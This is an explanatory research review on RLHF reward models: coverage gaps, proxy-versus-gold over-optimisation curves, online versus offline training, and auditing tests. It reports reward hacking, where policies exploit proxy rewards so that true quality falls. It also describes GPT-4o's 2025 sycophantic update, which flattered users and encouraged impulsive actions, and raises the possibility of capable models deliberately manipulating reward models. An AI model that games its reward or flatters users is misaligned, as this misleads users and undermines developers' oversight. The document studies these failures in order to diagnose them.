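In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the accuracy test that separates familiar responses from unfamiliar ones. They used a model in place of human annotators. In such experiments, a large *gold* reward model supplies the labels, and a smaller *proxy* reward model learns from them and guides training. Researchers can then compare the two models' rewards on as many responses as they like.

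The gold model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Dai and colleagues used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on them. Each proxy kept its language-model head, the part that predicts the next token, and learned to predict the text of the labelled responses as well as their scores. It could therefore estimate how likely each token was under the preference data, given the prompt and the text so far.

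In theory, a token is *supported* if that probability is above zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0001. A response is supported if all of its tokens are. The team collected every response that a 7-billion-parameter policy generated during RL, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and compared the proxy's ranking of each pair with the gold model's.

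| Run | Accuracy, supported responses | Accuracy, unsupported responses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% | 15.8 |

The paper's main text reports only the first of the three runs, which has the widest gap, and the average gap across all three is about 14 points. On supported responses, the proxy did about as well as on its held-out test set. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so the proxy's overall accuracy fell as the policy came to depend on it more.

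The criterion is much looser than the coverage conditions of offline RL theory. A 100-token response can meet it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the data, so its concentrability ratio could be extremely large. The proxy still scored such responses well, which suggests that it is accurate on new combinations of familiar wording and less accurate mainly when the wording itself is unfamiliar.

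However, the unsupported responses are probably also longer and from later in training, and either difference could lower accuracy by itself. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 10% of 100-token responses fail the criterion, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. Responses also grew almost to the maximum length under ordinary RL in this experiment. Comparing responses of the same length from the same stage of training would separate the effect of support from these other effects. Dai and colleagues also used the criterion in a training method that penalises the policy for unsupported tokens.

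### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately. They tested a reward model trained partly on OpenAI's summary comparisons after machine-translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
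|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries caused a drop of 6.6 points, translating the posts caused a drop of 2.0, and translating both caused a drop of 7.9, slightly less than the sum. The two mismatches did not multiply here as they do in Tang and colleagues' worst-case bound.

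Prompt shift may matter more in tasks other than summarization. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words in the posts at random, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the posts were completely random. The model apparently scored many summaries with little use of the post, perhaps by their fluency. A reward model could not score answers to medical questions this way as easily.

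In the same experiment, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted words in the summaries. After light changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. After heavy changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. They acknowledge that random word changes imitate tuning poorly. But a policy that drifts gradually will produce many responses that differ only slightly from the data, and they found that overconfidence was worst after slight changes.

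They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂). With translated summaries, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified about 71% of the other. A basic weakness of this method is that it relies on the absolute level of Bradley–Terry scores, which need not mean anything.

Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward is about as accurate as an explicit reward model on held-out pairs but less accurate on data from other sources. An auditor who tested only held-out pairs would therefore miss this difference.

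The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues had each reward model label fresh samples from a 2-billion-parameter policy, trained the policy on those labels with DPO, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The gain was more than three times as large with the explicit reward model, though the experiment tested only a single small policy.

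The widest shifts occur between datasets. Besides the reward models that learned from a weaker model's labels, Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the original labels and tested them across datasets, with these accuracies:

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
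| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18 points when tested on HH-RLHF, but only part of this is a failure to transfer. Even a model trained on HH-RLHF reaches only 72.6% there, probably because HH-RLHF's labels are noisier or the responses in its pairs are closer in quality. The transfer gap is the difference between the two models' scores on HH-RLHF, which is 11.7 points. The other 6.7 points of the loss reflect a harder test. Across all the datasets and both model families that Le and colleagues studied, the gap measured this way averaged 5.2 points.

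The accuracy test has the same problem, because pairs from a tuned policy may be harder than the held-out pairs. An auditor with a few thousand extra labels on policy samples can train a second reward model on them and test both models on the remaining policy pairs. The second model's gain in accuracy over the first shows how much of the drop new data could recover. In Le and colleagues' study, even this comparison mixes several causes, because the datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling rules.

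### Gold and proxy reward as KL grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens over a whole course of optimisation, whereas an accuracy test describes a policy at one moment. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy with RL, without a KL penalty in most runs, and separately with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

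Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the benefit wears off. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it can be calculated from n without estimating it from samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

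Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero, which is when α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β log d − β = 0 for RL.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. For RL, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. With α = 1, the peak is at 20 nats if β = 0.4 and at 106 nats if β = 0.3. A developer who fits the curve to the early part of a run will therefore get a very uncertain forecast of when to stop.

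Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in RL nearly the same α, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change it. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

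RL reached the same gold reward as best-of-n only at a much higher KL divergence. Ten nats is therefore a lot for best-of-n but may be little for RL, so an auditor should not apply a safe limit found for one method to the other.

The shape of the curve is some evidence about its cause. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold reward rises only Var(gold)/[Var(gold) + Var(noise)] times as much as the proxy, or half as much if the variances are equal. Noise of this kind can therefore widen the gap between the two rewards, but it can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, which is a coverage gap. They did not test this by adding labels on those responses, and noise with a different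 distribution could also cause a fall.

### Later tests of the curves

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the general pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Training without a separate reward model evidently does not prevent over-optimisation.

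Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in one experiment because human judges were too expensive. Under ordinary RL, the proxy reward rose throughout, but the policy's win rate against the initial model fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158. They call this a severe decline, but distinguishing a four-point difference from sampling noise takes about 1,200 comparisons at each stage, assuming the comparisons are independent.

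Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent test, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They studied the effect of the amount of data, which was the main gap in the earlier results. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

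The peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%. The trend held with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly, but log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

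Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given labelled response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. The second part of the limit comes from the number of candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates, and the best of m normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m). The limit implies that K should grow with log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, raising K beyond about 12 nats gains nothing.

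That figure is unsuitable as a stopping rule. The theory assumes that each response's reward is unrelated to every other's, so a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. In the experiments, the test prompts were new and the policy's responses to them had no labels, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising. The formula may therefore fit the results for a different reason than the one in the proof. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with actual policy training, to future work.

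### What benchmark scores predict

Most developers run neither test. They choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, where the pairs come from models other than the policy they will train.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked this practice with human judges. They tuned the same base model with several different reward models, then put the tuned models on Chatbot Arena for visitors to vote on. Among the top reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, went with a *worse* tuned model. Each tuned model required a full training run, so Frick and colleagues had only a handful to compare, and a correlation among the few best could easily change. Even so, the result is poor support for choosing between leading reward models by their benchmark rank.

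They built a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses from 20 leading models. The second contains 32 responses from a single model to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and tests whether the reward model prefers correct responses to incorrect ones. The second part is closer to what a reward model does in training, where it ranks responses from one policy that share a style and often contain similar mistakes.

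Reward models do poorly on such pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the correct response 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same model scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark whose responses come from 20 models and where guessing would give about 25%. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the origin of the responses explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

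Frick and colleagues consider 32 samples enough to imitate the shift that RL produces. Best-of-32 sampling has a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the starting model, whereas OpenAI's final summarisation policy was 18 nats from its starting point and Song and colleagues' DPO models were 45 nats or more from theirs. The benchmark may be a fair test for light tuning, but many policies move much further from their starting point than it tests. Even within 32 samples, many reward models over-optimised on programming problems, choosing worse answers as the number of samples grew.

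*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response among four, using mostly unpublished prompts from real users. Scores on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well, but RL results less well. Among reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score brought little improvement in RL results.

In RL, the tuned policy could be much worse when the reward model was built on a base model from a different family than the policy, even if the reward model had a high score. Differences between the reward model's training prompts and those used in RL also hurt results. The prompt effect is an ordinary coverage gap. The model family effect is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the network the reward model started from, not the responses annotators judged.

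*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies. Let Δ be the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as in DPO's loss. If the reward model labels a pair the wrong way round, the gradient of the loss changes by β∇Δ. The size and direction of this change vary between pairs, so two reward models that each mislabel 20% of pairs can push the policy to different places. The pairs that matter are those the policy generates during training, which no fixed benchmark contains. The paper did not measure the size of this effect.

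Held-out results can be informative in a narrower setting. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models of the same design, trained on the same kind of data, resist over-optimisation equally well if they have the same validation loss, whether they reached it through a larger model or more data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict best-of-n and RL results in that setting better than other benchmarks do. A benchmark seems most useful when its pairs resemble those the reward model will rank, so a developer who can run the policy might as well test on pairs of the policy's own outputs.

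### What a gold model cannot stand in for

A gold model is itself a trained reward model, so it has its own coverage gaps. Dai and colleagues' gold model was trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Much of the policy's wording that was absent from the proxy's data was probably absent from the gold model's data too. The 58% accuracy on those responses shows that the two models disagreed, but not how often the gold model was right.

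Errors that both models share are a bigger danger, because the test can't detect them. If both overrate long answers, the test will record their agreement as a success. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real annotators. The correlation probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it is.

Gold models are also more consistent than people, who often disagree about the same pair of responses. In the standard set-up, the gold model always labels the response it scores higher as the better one. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, imitates careless annotators but not two groups of people who want different things.

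A gold model also cannot reveal the difference between what annotators choose and what they want, because in these experiments its score is the truth by definition. Human annotators sometimes prefer a response that only appears to meet their needs, such as a confident answer with an error they did not notice, and a policy can learn to produce more such responses. Detecting them takes annotators with more time, expertise or tools than those who labelled the training data. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to manipulate the reward model deliberately, because models in 2022 were too weak. Current models are far more capable, so the 2022 curves may no longer describe the worst case.

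Drawing a whole curve requires scores for thousands of responses at every stage, and a gold model is still the only affordable way to get them. People can then check a few points on the curve. Having two annotators judge each of 330 pairs at five checkpoints takes 3,300 judgements, about 5% of the number of comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation dataset.

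## Telling a coverage gap from other causes

A tuned policy can turn out badly even if annotators have judged many responses like its own. For example, the labels may be noisy, or annotators may have rewarded something nobody wanted. Labelling the policy's new responses is expensive and would fix neither problem, so an auditor should look for other causes before paying for more labels. The strongest evidence against the coverage explanation comes from experiments on online training, in which the policy learns from its own fresh samples.

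### An experiment with shuffled data

Online training usually gives better results than training on a fixed dataset. Coverage is a natural explanation, because the online policy trains on responses that the dataset lacks. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO as the loss for both methods. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. Their four datasets were OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena.

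An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled each dataset. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a proxy model of the same size first trained on those pairs, then labelled new pairs generated by the policy. Although the online runs received no extra gold labels, their policies generally won more often at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

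The researchers then saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy offline, so that only the order differed. If coverage explained the whole gap, this policy should have matched the online one. On most of the datasets, it did little better than a policy trained on the dataset's original pairs. Chatbot Arena was the exception, with results much closer to those of online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples do not have to come from exactly the current policy.

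The shuffled data cover the online policy. If that policy changed little over the last tenth of the run, no response is more than about ten times as likely under the final policy as in the data. But offline training on the same pairs produces a different policy, which may drift into responses that the pairs don't contain. The experiment shows that adding the online run's responses to a dataset is not enough. Ruling out a coverage gap would also require comparing the offline policy's own samples with the shuffled data.

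Two of the study's other results favour the coverage explanation. When the policy imitated the preferred response in each pair, training on the shuffled data matched online training. With IPO, making the policy about 16 times larger narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of three tasks. Current models are far larger than 770 million parameters, so the main result may understate how much coverage matters for them.

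### Data from a better policy

A dataset can cover good responses and still be poor training data. Tang, Guo and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. Pairs with one response from an early online policy and one from the final policy also worked poorly. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

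This fits the earlier bound on J(π*) − J(π̂), which requires the data to cover both the best policy and the policy that training produces. The starting policy rarely writes responses like those of the final online policy. Training can widen the margin between two such responses with little useful effect on what the policy actually writes. A dataset of excellent responses can therefore still have a coverage gap.

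The same study's results also suggest a coverage gap in the reward model's data. As online training continued, the proxy agreed with the gold model less often about the policy's new pairs. The researchers suggest that this partly explains over-optimisation, but agreement may also have fallen because the pairs became harder to judge. Missing labels may therefore limit how far online training can go, even if they don't explain why it beats offline training.

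A policy's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs is not a reliable measure of the quality of its responses. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ranked less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60–70% correctly.

### The argument that both methods share an optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, RL on a reward model and DPO have the same optimal policies, whatever the coverage of the data. Reward-model training and DPO both select the reward function that best fits the annotators' choices, although in DPO that function is implicit in the policy. If reward models and policies can express the same reward functions, both methods select from the same set by the same criterion, so the same functions are optimal for both.

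The proof assumes that each method finds its exact optimum and that the policy network can represent that optimum. It does not show that the optimum is good, so coverage can strongly affect both methods without explaining any difference between them.

There was a difference in practice. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with DPO's loss throughout. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original human labels ranked them. The highest and lowest formed a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones, with these win rates:

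| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after ordinary DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

In another experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the supervised model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labelled them, so the dataset matched the starting policy. DPO reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 65.2%. A mismatch between the dataset and the starting policy therefore did not cause the gain from online DPO.

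These results suggest an inexpensive test. An auditor can sample many responses from the tuned policy, use the existing reward model to pick the best, and ask trusted annotators to compare those picks with ordinary samples. If the picks are clearly better, the existing labels contain information that training has not yet used, and there is no immediate need to collect new ones.

### Judging and generating

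Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than to learn complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the labels. RL then only has to search the policies that are optimal for such rules, whereas DPO has to search all policies. In support, they found that a larger reward model was no better at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, but a larger policy wrote better ones.

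If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this prediction. In the first, which used two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. To predict this score reliably, a reward model would have to have learned the reference, and a policy that had learned it could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below ordinary DPO's 0.354.

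Neither test is decisive. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset can cover them more easily, and the coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage, but a reward model that cannot learn its target would be little help under any theory.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models built on the same language model and trained with the same data and loss. The implicit models often did worse, both on familiar data and when the wording shifted. The paper presents evidence against the claim that they struggle because generating is harder than judging, and attributes the difference to how each type of model computes its reward. A modest change in wording could therefore be a larger coverage problem for DPO, which trains an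 implicit reward model, than for an explicit reward model.

### What divides the two theories

The main rival explanation is the result by Song and colleagues that DPO's data must cover all policies, while RL's must cover only those near the reference policy. They present it as a possible reason for the gap that Tang, Guo and colleagues measured. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

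The two theories differ in which rewards they allow. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so DPO can produce bad policies that RL rules out. Swamy and colleagues assume the reward model can express everything an implicit reward can, in which case RL can produce the same bad policies.

The two analyses also differ in what they assume about training. Song and colleagues assume only that the average error on the data is small, and ask how bad the policy could be, while Swamy and colleagues assume perfect optimisation and ask whether the two methods would agree. If an auditor's reward model has clipped or normalised scores, the setup is closer to the conditions of the coverage theory.

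*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues in its appendix that weak control of the KL divergence explains only part of the gap between online and offline training. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not completely close the gap, and the paper's own online and offline runs produced different results even though they used the same form of regularisation.

The source of the labels also matters. Kim and colleagues prove that online training can need far fewer labels than offline training, but they assume that the labels for each new batch come from an exact source of preferences. In the experiments with summaries and shuffled data, a reward model trained on the old labels judged the new responses, so those results measure what a developer can gain from sampling alone, not the value of new human judgements.

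### When the policy's own samples do not help

A policy's own samples cover that policy perfectly at the start of training, but they are not always the best data. Sun and colleagues compared such samples with UltraFeedback's responses in two rounds of DPO, using the same small preference model to label both. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

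| Training data | Llama 3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own samples | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset responses, both rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset responses, then own samples | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from the dataset. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own samples as from the dataset, but its own samples worked better once it had trained on the dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy benefits most from varied responses in the first stage of training and from high-quality ones in the second, when it can write them itself. Zephyr's results fit this account well. Phi-2's results are weak evidence for it because they changed by less than two points in any round.

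The strength of the KL penalty can also change which data work best. Matrenok and colleagues found that, on Magpie-Air, their method did better with a Llama model's own samples when the penalty was fairly strong (β = 0.1), but better with the stronger model's responses when it was weak (β = 0.003). A developer who tests only one value of β could mistake an effect of the penalty for a fault in the data.

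In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested training on another model's data in seven European languages. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs chosen from its own responses, then on pairs from aya-3B, a smaller model. The same reward model scored both sets. Training on its own responses improved EuroLLM's benchmark scores in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. Training on aya-3B's responses improved scores by at most 1.7 points and lowered several.

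The researchers conclude that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not, but the experiment cannot separate the two, because aya-3B is also the weaker model. The advantage of EuroLLM's own responses is also inconsistent. When the researchers trained on all seven languages together, EuroLLM's own responses raised its scores by an average of 0.4 points and aya-3B's by 0.2. Danish and Italian scores were higher with aya-3B's responses.

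The study also found no benefit from online training. On Danish tasks, offline DPO on EuroLLM's own responses gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The researchers suspect that repeated training against the reward model amplified its biases. They tested only one language with a reduced number of samples and call the result suggestive.

### Noisy labels

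Random labelling errors shrink the differences in reward between responses. If annotators would choose the better response 95% of the time but a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, the labels favour it 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward falls from 2.9 to 1.2. For this pair, that has the same effect on the KL-regularised optimum as multiplying β by 2.4. The order of the two responses does not change, so more labels of the same kind can compensate for the noise. Pairs close in quality need about 2.8 times as many labels.

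A coverage gap mainly lowers the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the tuned policy, while random noise lowers it on held-out pairs too. But annotators may find the policy's pairs harder to judge, as they did with samples from OpenAI's summarisation policies. An auditor should therefore measure agreement between annotators on both sets before comparing the reward model's accuracy on them.

Collecting more labels does not remove systematic errors. Kim and colleagues note that if the source of labels is wrong, online training converges to that source's preferences. If annotators consistently mistake length for thoroughness, each new round trains the policy to write longer answers.

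Converting scores into binary labels can also distort good feedback. Matrenok and colleagues found length bias in DPO and SimPO even though a reward model trained to resist such bias had ranked the pairs. Policies trained directly on that model's scores showed little length bias. The researchers suspect that the binary labels lost the information that had corrected the bias. New responses labelled in the same way would probably not restore that information.

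### A reward model too simple for the preferences

The Bradley–Terry model requires preferences to fit a single ranking for each prompt. Swamy and colleagues call this requirement unreasonable when labels come from many annotators. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two-thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the model fits the same reward to all three responses, however many labels it is trained on.

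No ranking of these three responses can predict more than 56% of the choices. A model that takes both responses as input together, the type Tang, Guo and colleagues used as their proxy, can represent the cycle and predict 67%. A developer can train such a model on the existing data and compare its accuracy with the ordinary reward model's. If that model does much better on familiar pairs, the ordinary reward model is too simple, and labels on new responses would not help it.

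A reward model can also be too small, or too limited in the features it has learned. It then makes errors even on pairs like those it trained on, and adding more such pairs barely helps. Developers can check for this by training a larger model on the same labels. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation task, however, the size of the reward model made almost no difference, so a larger one may not solve the problem.

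### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model had become sycophantic. The company had finished releasing the update three days earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

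The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not attribute the failure to missing training data.

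Adding a signal to the reward can change which answer scores higher, even when the data has no gap. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and user ratings score it 3 points above. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If their weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. This can happen even if both signals predict their own feedback perfectly on these responses, because the fault is in what the combined reward favours.

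Before the release, OpenAI tested the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They were judging the new model's own responses, so the sycophancy was not missed for lack of on-policy feedback. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' reactions. If ordinary users supply both the training labels and the test labels, and they prefer agreement, a model that learns to agree with them will also do well on the test.

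OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality could not capture every preference of 500 million weekly users. Experts with a written standard can judge whether an answer is honest, but they cannot decide for all those users how warm it should be.

### Matching test results to causes

To use the table, the auditor needs reward-model scores and new human labels for both held-out pairs and pairs from the tuned policy. Several causes can be present at once. For example, a reward model trained on noisy labels may also fail on unfamiliar responses. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests after fixing one problem.

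| Test result | Likely cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is accurate on held-out pairs but not on policy pairs, and training on new policy pairs restores much of its accuracy | Coverage gap | Test familiar and unfamiliar responses of similar length separately |
| Accuracy is lower on policy pairs, but training on new policy pairs barely helps | Policy pairs that are harder to judge, or a reward model that is too limited | Compare annotator agreement on both sets, then try a larger reward model |
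| Accuracy is low on both sets, and annotators often contradict their own earlier choices | Noisy labels | Have careful annotators relabel a sample of old pairs |
| Annotators are consistent individually but disagree as groups, and accuracy is low even on training pairs | Reward model too simple for the preferences | Train a model that reads both responses together, or one for each group |
| The reward model agrees with ordinary annotators on policy pairs, but experts reject the responses it favours | Feedback that rewards the wrong thing | Test for the specific fault, such as sycophancy, and vary the weight of each reward signal |
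| The existing reward model picks clearly better responses from the tuned policy's samples | Training that has not fully used the existing labels | Train online with the existing reward model |
| Another model's responses improve the policy more than its own samples do | Starting policy too weak to supply good examples | Train on the other model's responses first, then try the policy's own samples again |

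## Collecting new labels from the current policy

When the tests indicate a coverage gap, developers can address it directly by having annotators judge the tuned policy's current outputs. But the new labels lead to a new reward model and then a new policy with different tendencies, so developers have to repeat the process, which is called iterated collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through labelling, reward modelling and tuning only once.

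### One round

A typical round has six steps:

1. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt from the latest policy, using recent prompts. They save the name of the model that wrote each response and the response's log-probability.
2. Annotators compare the responses under the same written guidelines as before.
3. Before retraining anything, developers test the old reward model on the new pairs. This is the accuracy test for a coverage gap, and it needs no extra labels.
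4. They set some of the new pairs aside for testing, add the rest to the older data and train a new reward model.
5. They tune a policy against the new reward model, usually starting again from the supervised model.
6. They compare the new policy with the previous one and decide whether to keep it. If they do, it supplies the responses for the next round.

The last comparison can take almost no extra work. For Llama 2, Meta sampled from both the new model and its predecessor in the next batch, so annotators compared the two versions as part of their usual labeling. Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set.

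### From continuous labels to weekly batches

In OpenAI's first experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training. They trained a reward model before RL began and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. As a control, they trained other policies using the same number of labels, all of which compared the original model's responses.

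Fresh labels helped with summarisation. With 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the policy trained on fresh labels to the control policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match its results table.) The control policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

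Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a happy or vivid style. With 5,000 labels, the policy trained on fresh labels won 50% of comparisons for happiness and 52% for vividness. These policies had moved about 10 and 6 nats from the original model, respectively, but the old labels still worked, probably because a happy tone is easy to recognise in unfamiliar wording.

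Continuous collection made mistakes hard to catch. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Annotators also favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues did not notice in time. They recommended working in batches instead, finishing each round of tuning with a fixed reward model before collecting labels on the tuned model's outputs.

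In 2022, Anthropic began collecting new labels in roughly weekly batches. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that responses from RL-tuned models mostly receive high reward model scores, a range where the older data had few examples. Labelling these responses should therefore teach the reward model to tell good responses from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained without the new data.

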